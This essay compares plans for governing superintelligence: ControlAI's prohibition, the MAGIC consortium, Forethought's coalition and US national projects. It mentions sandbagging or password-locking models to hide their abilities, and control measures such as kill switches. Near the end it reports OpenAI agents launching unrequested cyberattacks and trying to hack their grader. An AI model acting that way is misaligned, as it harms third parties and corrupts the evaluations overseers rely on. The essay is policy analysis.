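National laws might fail if countries believed their rivals were cheating, or if a company or rogue state built superintelligence in secret. The goal of Phase 1 is an international oversight system that survives both problems. A treaty would commit states to common rules, and international institutions would keep those rules in force.

One of these institutions is GUARD, a global project for alignment research. ControlAI's short summary doesn't mention it, but it affects where the plan belongs among the options in this comparison. Phase 0 is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years, and that appears to include GUARD. During that time, the project could study how to make AI safe but couldn't build superintelligence.

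It is less clear how capable GUARD's own systems could be. One early commenter saw the plan as a variant of an AI Manhattan Project, with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability. The commenter also suggested that GUARD could raise money by selling stock and access to its models. On that reading, GUARD would build useful, advanced AI and would closely resemble the strict joint project described earlier. If GUARD mainly did research, the plan would be closer to MIRI's halt.

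*A Narrow Path* proposes a halt that includes a joint project. Miotti had also co-written the proposal for MAGIC, the exclusive multinational consortium. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommended the consortium together with a global cap on training compute and safety evaluations before critical experiments. The cap and the evaluations resemble the licences and safety justifications in *A Narrow Path*, but under the 2024 plan countries would prohibit superintelligence first and set up shared research afterwards. ControlAI would bring countries into that research while the prohibition is still in force, whereas MIRI would accept a joint project only as a possible way out of the halt.

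The joint project also has a political purpose. A state may be more willing to keep enforcing the prohibition on its own companies if its scientists take part in the work that could end it. That doesn't show that states would agree to a prohibition in the first place.

### Phase 2: Flourishing

Once the oversight system is stable, researchers would develop what ControlAI calls a "science and metrology of intelligence", metrology being the science of measurement. Engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will hold before building it, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what a new model will be able to do. Regulators in Phase 0 therefore have to use compute as a rough substitute for intelligence. If they could measure intelligence, they could limit it directly, and developers could design a system to stay below a chosen level.

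Miotti evidently considers the science of intelligence a large part of the plan. His interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, includes about twenty minutes on it and about ten minutes each on global coordination and the monitoring of training runs.

ControlAI wants transformative AI to be built eventually. It hopes that AI under human control could end disease and extreme poverty, provide virtually limitless energy and lengthen lives. A twenty-year prohibition would delay these benefits, at least insofar as they depend on the most advanced systems.

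ControlAI's conditions for ending the prohibition are closer to MIRI's than the twenty-year figure suggests. Both groups want people to understand how to control AI before anyone builds superintelligence, and neither plan would lift its restrictions automatically on a set date. If people still lacked a science of intelligence after twenty years, ControlAI's reasoning would support an extension. MIRI's conditions concern evidence of success, while ControlAI describes the science and engineering that people would need.

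MIRI's treaty could end as soon as its members were confident that development was safe, whereas ControlAI designed its measures to last at least twenty years. A breakthrough in safety research in the fifth year would therefore raise the question of whether to keep ControlAI's prohibition after its main technical justification had gone. With a minimum period, however, companies and investors know that they can't simply wait for the first hopeful result and demand an early end.

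The plan also depends more on alignment being hard than MIRI's ranking does, since that ranking rests partly on the risks of war and lock-in. ControlAI's argument starts from the risk of extinction, and most of Phase 0 protects against systems that nobody can control. If alignment difficulty falls at levels 1–3 of the scale, existing methods would already do much of what Phase 2 is supposed to achieve. One country could still impose its will on others, but it is hard to justify a twenty-year ban on AIs improving AIs by that concern alone.

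### Objections and replies

The first condition attracted criticism as soon as the plan appeared. One critic thought the line between a major and a minor role for AI would be either too strict to implement or too weak to matter. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to write a function that searches for better training settings, then edits the result. The programmer could have written it alone, but the assistant did it much faster. It is hard to say how much time the assistant must save before its role becomes major, and AI companies would have strong incentives to stretch what counts as minor.

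The critic also doubted that the condition was necessary, because it was disputed whether AI systems would accidentally improve each other beyond human control, and there were better ways to stop malicious people from using AI to speed up their work. A less burdensome plan could keep the other conditions and test whether developers can contain their systems even if those systems try to misbehave.

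ControlAI replied that the full policy was narrower than the critic had assumed, because it covered only found systems and left most harmless software alone. The critic answered that found systems include nearly all useful modern AI, including ChatGPT. The critic seems right, because the definition exempts conventional programs, but the disputed cases involve language models that help write code, and those are found systems. ControlAI would still need a workable test of what counts as a major role.

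Another early reader objected that monitoring large data centres would do little to prevent better algorithms, the problem that makes a twenty-year prohibition so difficult. Companies can also get around the rules by training several models below the threshold and merging them into a more capable one. Or they can let a model use more compute when it answers a question, which improves its performance without adding to training compute, so a licence that covered only training would miss it. Regulators might catch some of these cases through safety justifications if they examined the finished system and didn't rely on the company's paperwork.

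In 2025, Apart Research ran a ControlAI policy sprint, a short research competition. According to Longterm Wiki, one project looked for weaknesses in the plan. One criticism concerned China, where regulators have little independence from political leaders and local officials might protect an AI company that brought growth and prestige to their region. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors.

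ControlAI could fix this by no longer requiring regulators to be independent and focusing on competence and outside verification. China's civil nuclear regulators work within ministries led by the Communist Party, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects facilities there. This would change the design of ControlAI's regulators but not what they prohibit.

The order of the phases causes a different problem. *A Narrow Path* deals mainly in Phase 1 with states that break the rules, after the first laws and commitments are in place. A country deciding whether to join would want to know at the start what happens if a rival cheats. Critics therefore wanted the incentives introduced earlier, for example by offering members access to advanced chips or a prominent role in GUARD.

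Some readers also questioned the evidence in the introduction. To support the claim that people can create AI that rivals humanity, ControlAI cited a 2023 article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. It gave no source for the claim that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader who checked these references thought the first claim was probably true anyway, and another noted that missing references don't make a claim false. The poor sourcing weakens the introduction, but the case for a prohibition depends much more on whether people can control superintelligence than on what it would cost.

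### The campaign for a ban

ControlAI has since turned the plan into a lobbying campaign, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform lawmakers, civil servants, journalists and everyone else relevant in the democratic process, and persuade them to take a position. Any citizen can take part. In a companion piece, preserved as Longterm Wiki's *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI criticizes other plans for addressing only parts of the problem and for proceeding secretively, slowly and undemocratically.

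The policies are a simpler version of Phase 0. Each country would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit dangerous capabilities, including automated AI research and hacking. Before running an AI, companies would have to show that it will not use prohibited capabilities, and advanced development would require a licence. Countries would pass these laws at home first and then press for a treaty. The policies include neither the twenty-year period nor GUARD, so ControlAI's current proposal to lawmakers is closer to a plain prohibition than *A Narrow Path* was.

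ControlAI reports that in less than three months, its UK pilot campaign won public support from more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties, over a third of those it had briefed. This suggests that the argument can persuade politicians who agree to hear it. It is weak evidence about Parliament as a whole, because ControlAI apparently briefed only about sixty parliamentarians, and supporting a campaign is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that restricts a national industry. ControlAI has also drafted bills for the UK and the US.

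By June 2026 the campaign was openly seeking a treaty. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Like MIRI's claim that no one wins a race to ASI, this argument is persuasive if superintelligence would almost certainly escape control. A government that put the risk at 5% might still think building it was in its interest, particularly if it expected a rival to go ahead and believed that success would bring lasting military dominance. ControlAI therefore has to convince governments that alignment is hard before it can rely on their shared interest in a ban.

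## The case for one joint project

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy and colleagues (Miotti among them) proposed a year before *A Narrow Path*, is a strict joint project that would ban all other advanced AI development. Its main purpose is to prevent anyone from building AI that people can't control. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligence, is at least as worried that one country will end up in sole control of it, and the design in its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is quite different.

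### Why MAGIC needs a monopoly

Some 2023 proposals relied on auditors to examine an AI system after its developer had finished building it. Hausenloy and colleagues think that is too late, because a system's abilities can improve rapidly during training. They compare AI to biological weapons, which governments regulate without waiting for someone to make one. They argue that overseers need to monitor training and stop it at the first sign of dangerous abilities, and that this requires a single facility and a ban on development everywhere else.

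This argument shows that someone should supervise training, but supervisors could do that at several licensed companies. Hausenloy and colleagues give a better reason for a monopoly when they discuss safer kinds of AI. One is a cognitive emulation, a system that imitates human-like reasoning so that people can predict its limits. Another is the Open Agency model, which keeps a system's knowledge of the world separate from its planning and acting. They admit that neither could compete with a black-box model that had more compute. In a market, a company that ignored these safer designs would have the more capable product, but a monopoly could use them without being overtaken by a rival.

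### The four features

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported.

MAGIC's exclusivity depends on limiting compute, and the proposal suggests two thresholds. For training runs above a lower Frontier Threshold, national authorities would require reports, closer monitoring and regular audits. Above a higher Horizon Threshold, only MAGIC could train a model. The proposal suggests setting the Horizon Threshold at $10^{24}$ FLOP but gives no figure for the lower one. Member states would order cloud companies, which rent computers to almost all AI developers, to block runs above the Horizon Threshold. At first this would need little new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already record the size of their customers' jobs.

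In the long run, members would also have to track the chips themselves and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. They expect that number to rise as chips become cheaper. MAGIC would also have to lower its compute limit as algorithms improved.

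Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as the largest existing ones (GPT-4, in 2023) and try to make them easier to interpret and more limited in what they could do. They would first aim for a provably safe model no more capable than existing ones, and would slowly build more capable systems only after reaching that goal. But if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller black-box model, anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

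Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. Sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would see only their own part of the work, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison if they leaked classified information. The site would have to be neutral, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both the US and China. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. The example isn't very reassuring, since Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that one secretive centre might do worse research than many independent groups, and would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise.

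Any country could join, and members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the earliest benefits to be scientific discoveries from narrow AI systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. General-purpose systems would come later and might automate a large part of the economy. Members would then need a formula for dividing the profits, and this would probably be the hardest thing to negotiate. Hausenloy and colleagues say only that the division should be equitable.

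Open membership conflicts with tight security, because every additional country brings more people who could leak or steal the technology. Hausenloy and colleagues would let all members take part in the ban and share the rewards, but admit only a small, carefully chosen group to the most sensitive research. Some governments would then give up their own advanced AI for a project whose work they couldn't inspect.

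### A halt with one exception

MAGIC is a halt for everyone outside the consortium. It differs from a global moratorium only in that a single developer may continue. *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), a post by the futurist David Wood on the blog dw2, sorts strategies by how many organisations may legally work towards ASI: many, one or none.

Hausenloy and colleagues say they "do not address the political feasibility of implementing a moratorium" or the laws needed to enforce one. They do sketch a possible route, in which the US and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced AI development would first impose national moratoriums. These could later become the basis for a treaty.

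Supporters of MAGIC, the proposed joint project, also cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out CFCs, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. The protocol shows that countries can agree to give up a dangerous technology. But industry had safer chemicals to replace CFCs, whereas nobody has yet built safe AI to replace black-box models, so MAGIC would have to invent it after the ban had begun.

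Hausenloy and colleagues present MAGIC as one possible scenario and say that other institutions could work alongside it. They do not estimate whether states would agree to MAGIC, so anyone comparing it with other strategies has to make that estimate.

### If the consortium can't solve alignment

Hausenloy and colleagues claim only that safer designs seem possible in theory, and they have little empirical evidence for them. They don't predict that MAGIC will solve alignment. One of their arguments is that humans are an existing example of human-level intelligence that doesn't wipe out humanity. This shows that relatively safe minds of human ability are possible, but not that anyone can engineer one or that it would stay safe if it became far more intelligent.

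If the research fails, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs, leaving the world in a halt with no end date. If alignment turned out to be impossible, the halt would be permanent, even though Hausenloy and colleagues describe their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship".

The MAGIC proposal does not specify what would count as proof of safety, though much depends on it. A loose standard could let MAGIC continue when it should stop, but a strict one could keep it waiting even if alignment were fairly easy, because a method can work reliably long before anyone can prove that it does. A long wait would also put pressure on the people applying the standard. Members would receive discoveries from narrow AI but none of the larger economic benefits, and governments that had joined for those benefits might demand an easier test or leave.

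Miotti was more explicit about the burden of proof in *Taking control*, written for the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. MAGIC could build a powerful system only once its researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could do so safely. He acknowledged that experts did not know how to produce such evidence.

### Miotti's change of plan

*Taking control* made the consortium part of a larger plan. (The current version names Miotti as its only author, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also credits Akash Wasil.) MAGIC would enforce the global compute cap and maintain a "kill switch", a set of procedures for quickly stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Regulators would hold regular drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. If governments couldn't impose the cap immediately, Miotti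 wanted them at least to build the means to impose it later, much like the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher proposed in 2025.

Under Miotti's timetable, one major country would cap training compute, build a kill switch and draft a treaty. Other governments would consider the treaty at a second summit six months after the first, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year. A second summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, but no such treaty followed. By October 2024, Miotti's plans spanned two decades.

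His published reasons for the new plan don't include criticism of the old one. In the post announcing *A Narrow Path*, the ControlAI team wrote that they had found no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem. They presumably thought MAGIC incomplete too, since it set aside the politics and law of the ban, but the post doesn't mention it.

In his Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti estimates that superintelligence could arrive in three to fifteen years, and he considers even five to ten years a challenging deadline for governments. He calls the twenty-year figure a "forcing function" that made his team check whether their measures were strong enough. He thinks countries could build the necessary institutions and science in less time, but wants to allow for delays.

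Miotti had also become less satisfied with compute limits, on which MAGIC's ban depended. He still considered compute the best available stand-in for a model's intelligence. But limits on training compute miss gains from better algorithms and from extra compute used when a model answers, as in OpenAI's then-new o1. He therefore wanted rules that didn't rely on thresholds alone, and *A Narrow Path* also prohibits certain abilities.

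The new plan's goal is also narrower. MAGIC would have kept building more powerful general-purpose systems if it could prove them safe. In the interview, Miotti says the last phase of the new plan should produce transformative AI as a tool for people. He explicitly excludes superintelligence, which he describes as a possible "successor species". A consortium with a mandate to keep building more capable systems doesn't fit that goal very well.

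He has not necessarily rejected joint projects. GUARD, the alignment research project in *A Narrow Path*, keeps part of the idea. A version of *Taking control* dated 30 September 2025 still recommends MAGIC, but it also still gives advice for the 2023 summit, so he may not have revised it much. On dw2, Wood recommends a similar sequence, in which nobody may build ASI at first and a single global body might do so later if the science of intelligence goes well.

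### Forethought's coalition of democracies

Forethought published its note on 26 January 2026 as part of a series on international AGI projects. The author describes it as work in progress from a line of research that Forethought doesn't currently plan to pursue. An appendix sets out a draft treaty in plain English and is also included in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*.

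AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. This definition is stricter than many. The author focuses on a coalition of democratic countries that includes the US, and compares it with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Drawbacks of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A government project run by the US alone | Other members limit American power, so an AI-enabled dictatorship is less likely; more legitimacy; better prospects for a formal agreement to share benefits; possibly a longer lead, with more time to pause and less pressure to build dangerous military technology | More bureaucracy, which could lose the lead or cause mistakes that end in AI takeover; more participants, which could make secrets harder to protect |
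| Private companies under regulation | A monopoly is more likely, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment; governments could improve security | Centralised power that someone could abuse; less innovation |
| A global project led by the UN | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; China is less likely to take part, which could lead to a race or conflict |

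The Forethought paper tentatively calls the coalition "the most desirable feasible proposal." The main worries are that the coalition would be a very unusual way to govern, make poor decisions because of bureaucracy, and concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

The main alternatives don't include a halt, so this conclusion doesn't rank the coalition against one. The author doesn't explain the omission, but it may be because political feasibility comes first on the author's list of requirements. The coalition does worse on legitimacy and Chinese participation than the UN project, the alternative closest to MAGIC.

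### Intelsat for AGI

The design follows Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The US would make day-to-day decisions, and other countries would have a real say in a few major ones. Forethought expects this to make the project easier for the US to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join. Taiwan is also essential to chip production, but it would not be a founder because its absence might make China more willing to participate.

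The US would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US alone or any four founders could therefore block a major decision.

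These checks on American power may be weaker than they look, because companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the entire 23% and their shares didn't count towards the total, the American share of the votes would be

$$\frac{52}{77} \approx 67.5\%,$$

which is just over two-thirds. The need for agreement among the founders would then be the only voting rule restraining the US, and Forethought's draft treaty leaves it out. This is probably an oversight. The author believes that most of the benefit of an international project comes from having a monopoly and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

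The design also includes physical safeguards, since a country that had just built AGI might ignore a treaty. Half of the project's computing would be outside the US. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a model without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The author concedes that the US might not accept the kill switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own share of the chips.

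Members could train their own models with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP only if the project approved and could check that they weren't giving the models the ability to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so much more development could continue outside the project. Countries that didn't join but respected the limit would receive access to the project's models and a share of its profits, while countries that broke it would lose all trade in AI.

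### Going faster in order to slow down

Unlike MAGIC, which would begin by slowing AI development, Forethought's project would begin by speeding it up. It would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This is meant to give the project a large enough lead to slow down or pause at the most dangerous moments. The proposal says that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable, and it would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over its development.

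Going slowly would be most useful once AI systems can do research, because they could then do far more safety work than people can. According to the author, these systems wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned. If they were only about as capable as humans, developers could control them or pay them, as they pay human workers.

This argument is much more optimistic about alignment than MAGIC's plan. It doesn't use the ten-level scale, but its reasoning fits the lower and middle levels, where imperfect systems can still do useful work and researchers can learn from failures. At levels 8–10, experiments on weaker systems would be a poor guide to stronger ones, and the project might have spent its money reaching dangerous systems sooner.

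The standard for safety is also looser. Forethought's treaty calls for extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control, and for a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer tests for dangerous abilities and decides what precautions they require. Miotti rejected such policies in *Taking control*, partly because companies wrote and enforced their own. That objection wouldn't apply to a policy that governments adopted by a two-thirds vote. His other objection, that these policies treat a system as safe until a test shows it is dangerous, would still apply.

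### Would the US join?

Hausenloy and colleagues expect shared benefits, influence over AI's development and greater safety to attract members. Forethought's author concentrates on what might persuade the US. The US would share the cost, attract foreign scientists, secure its supply of chips and largely control a monopoly. Other countries could also apply pressure. Those in the chip supply chain could refuse to sell the US essential equipment or threaten to sell it to China instead. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks or even military strikes if the US built AGI alone. Their motive would be strong because an American project could leave them with no say over the technology and, at worst, no power at all.

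The author admits that many of these threats are far from likely at present. They would become more plausible if governments believed that AI was about to start improving itself very quickly, and American leaders would then also make greater sacrifices. But the author thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as about as important as electricity or the internet, and that this would make an international project less likely.

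In a footnote, Forethought's author says they have become more hesitant about whether the project is desirable at all, for two reasons. AI systems may speed up software progress less dramatically than the author had expected, which would make a large lead matter less. Ordinary commercial incentives may also be enough to solve alignment, which would reduce the need for a monopoly to give companies more time. Neither possibility does much to reduce the risk that one government will use aligned AI to establish a dictatorship.

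## The case for a national project

Some people who share Forethought's fear of an AI-enabled dictatorship expect it to come from China. They want the US and its allies to build the most capable AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for this in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to get AI that is much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Amodei made a similar argument that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI.

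Aschenbrenner considers a government AGI project inevitable and expects the US government to recognize the need for one around 2027. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to stay ahead in AI, but private companies could do the building. Barnett and Scher's scenario combines the two proposals, so their objections to a government-run project apply less to Amodei's.

### Why supporters want a lead

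The argument starts from the belief that AGI is near. Aschenbrenner forecasts progress by counting tenfold increases in effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms), as Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. In a co-written *Wall Street Journal* article, Amodei (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Such systems could complete tasks that take people months or years, including designing new weapons.

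Supporters also assume that rivals will keep developing AGI whatever the US does. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) writes that "China isn't at all out of the game yet" and that American laboratories protect their secrets so badly that they are practically giving them to the Chinese Communist Party. If that is right, an American halt would give China the lead.

A lead is also supposed to make AI safer by allowing pauses, as in Forethought's plan. Suppose an American project is two months ahead of a Chinese one and finds signs that its newest model is deceiving its testers. If it stops for three months to investigate, it falls behind. With a two-year lead, it could stop for that long several times and still be ahead. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks safety requires a healthy lead. The argument is the strongest part of the case because it gives people who worry about misalignment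 a reason to support the project.

Finally, the leader could set terms for everyone else. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and wants the government project to work with democratic allies and establish a nonproliferation regime. Amodei's coalition would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" (quoted in Tegmark, *The AGI Entente Delusion*). It would back its position with military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that cooperated. A writer for the Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news site, found the idea of using AI to make the West scarier than its enemies "almost convincing".

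The claim that rivals won't stop has the least support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the threat of China to argue for looser regulation and military contracts, and suggests that they may misrepresent China's aims. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that descriptions like Aschenbrenner's make a dangerous race more likely.

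China can compete. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. But this doesn't show what the Chinese government would do if the US offered to stop under a deal both sides could check. Supporters of a national project can reply that they don't need to be certain, because the consequences would be severe if the US stopped alone and was wrong about China.

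### How hard its supporters expect alignment to be

Aschenbrenner calls reliable control of AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem", though he thinks it can be solved. He warns that "things could easily go off the rails during a rapid intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research and quickly produce much more capable successors.

He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback won't work on superhuman systems, which rules out level 2 of the difficulty scale and probably the whole bottom band. His plan is to align somewhat superhuman models with experimental methods, then use AI systems to do much of the remaining alignment research. He gives no number himself, but that plan fits levels 4–7, and his warnings about failure suggest the upper half of that range. It doesn't fit level 8, where methods that worked on one generation of systems can fail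 on the next.

Aschenbrenner, like Forethought, needs the first automated researchers only to be trustworthy enough to do useful work. Someone who placed aligning superintelligence itself at level 8 could still support the plan if they expected these researchers to solve the theoretical problems in time. Aschenbrenner's position therefore depends on both how hard alignment is and how quickly AI can do safety research.

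Amodei seems more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well, so he expects lessons from them to apply to stronger systems. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he claimed that the right choices can make the risks very small and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Levels 3–6 are a reasonable reading, with the lower end reflecting his emphasis on careful work by developers and the upper end his hopes for interpretability.

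The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that competent developers with moderate caution can make the risk of advanced AI acceptable. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's strategy depends on this claim, because building advanced AI to set a good example makes sense only if the claim is true.

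Automated alignment research also has to start before anyone has solved alignment, so nobody can yet trust the AI systems doing it. In one possible approach that Barnett and Scher describe, developers would first show that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable system, they would show that they could contain it even if it tried to cause one, and later that it has the right goals. They would start to rely on its judgement only after that. Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone could construct and follow a safe enough version of this plan in the near future.

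### What a US project would have to do

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. Barnett and Scher list seven harder requirements, and the project would fall short of its goals if it failed at any of them. The first two columns of the table below summarise their list, and the third is an inference about what happens as alignment gets harder.

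| Requirement | Examples of failure | Effect of harder alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead | China overtakes the US | The lead has to last longer because safety work takes longer |
| Stop proliferation | Terrorists obtain AI that helps them make biological weapons | Thieves have more time to steal the technology |
| Avoid war | Russia threatens nuclear war, or a US-China confrontation escalates | Rivals have more time to act, and may also fear an AI that nobody controls |
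| Overcome hardware and software limits | The project needs more compute than the US has, or automated research brings too little progress | AI researchers need closer supervision, which slows them down |
| Avoid misaligned systems | Alignment is too hard, or it is easy but the project rushes | The requirement itself gets harder, and at level 10 it is impossible |
| Turn the lead into a decisive advantage | Nuclear deterrence still works, or rivals sabotage the new technology | The government can't rely on its AI to design or operate decisive weapons |
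| Avoid abuse of power | Someone uses AI to seize power, or fear of abuse stops the government from using it at all | A would-be dictator may lose control of the AI too |

Harder alignment therefore makes the first six requirements more difficult to meet, while the seventh may get easier.

Needing to meet all seven is demanding. If the project had a 90% chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, its overall chance of success would be

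$$0.9^7 \approx 48\%.$$

The real chances are not independent. Good security, for example, both protects the lead and keeps weapons from terrorists, so success at one would make success at the other more likely. The failures also differ in how much harm they do. If AI progress stalled because the hardware wasn't good enough, the government would have wasted a lot of money, but the world would be in much less danger than after a war.

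The project might also not know how much time it has for safety work. A Chinese developer could hide its models' abilities by making them do badly on tests or by locking their best abilities behind a password, and researchers have no general method for finding the limit of what a model can do. The Americans might stop for too long if they overestimated their lead, and would rush unnecessarily if they underestimated it.

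According to The Decoder, Amodei addresses the abuse of power in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* by demanding that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This is a good rule, but a government that wanted to break it would control the most powerful AI in the world, so other institutions would have to be strong enough to stop it.

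Barnett and Scher think a national project, despite its dangers, could help a later halt in some ways. If all advanced AI development in the US were in one place, the government would have fewer developers to shut down. If the people running the project decided its strategy was too dangerous, they could turn to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher also suggest that it might be safer to aim for one specific strategic capability than to build superintelligence and look for a use afterwards.

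### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for joining a race are also reasons to avoid it. (Katzke also co-wrote Martin and colleagues' analysis.) Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that might lead the US to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors that put their own survival first. They conclude that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

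The risk of war follows most directly, because a state that puts survival first has a reason to act before a rival's superintelligence is ready. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on *The Manhattan Trap*, adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

The other two risks depend on further assumptions. A race makes loss of control more likely only if speed leads to mistakes that matter, which depends on how hard alignment is. A rushed project might still succeed at level 1 or 2, while even a slow one would probably fail at level 8 or above without a theoretical breakthrough. Racing probably matters most at the levels in between, where Aschenbrenner's position seems to fit. The danger to democracy depends on who controls the project and whether courts, legislatures and allies can restrain them.

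Both starting assumptions are also questionable. If nuclear deterrence survived superintelligence, rivals would have less to fear, but the US would also have less reason to race. Someone could still want a lead for economic reasons, and *The Manhattan Trap* is a weaker argument against that view. Governments also may not reason about AI the way the argument requires. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", reported by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, treats AI as an ordinary contest and omits the possibility that the AI itself wins.

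Katzke and Futerman also think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. They disagree with the common view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. The invented numbers below show how much a country might value each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
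| Country holds back | 80 | 10 |
| Country races | 60 | 30 |

If $q$ is the probability that the rival holds back, the country should hold back when

$$80q + 10(1-q) > 60q + 30(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above 50%. A country that was less sure of its rival would race, even though both would be better off if neither did. A trust dilemma therefore makes cooperation possible without making it automatic, and a reliable way to check on the rival could be worth a great deal.

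Which kind of dilemma a country faces can depend on how hard it thinks alignment is. A country that thought alignment was easy and expected to win without a war might value racing alone at 90 instead of 60. Racing would then be its better choice whatever the rival did, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. A serious risk of war could still lower that value below 80. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

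The best reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that it describes a close race, which supporters of a lead want to avoid. In a May 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic argued that democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 and escape a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" with China. To do this, they would tighten controls on chips, stop Chinese companies from copying American models and adopt AI faster themselves. A country that far ahead could slow down for safety without needing anyone else to agree.

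This addresses the worry about loss of control fairly well, as long as the leader does slow down, but it doesn't address the worry about war, because a larger American lead gives China more to fear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks why the US should expect to control an AI so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer matter.

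### Amodei's change of pace

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares alignment research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident that alarmed him. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take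 over the entire internet.

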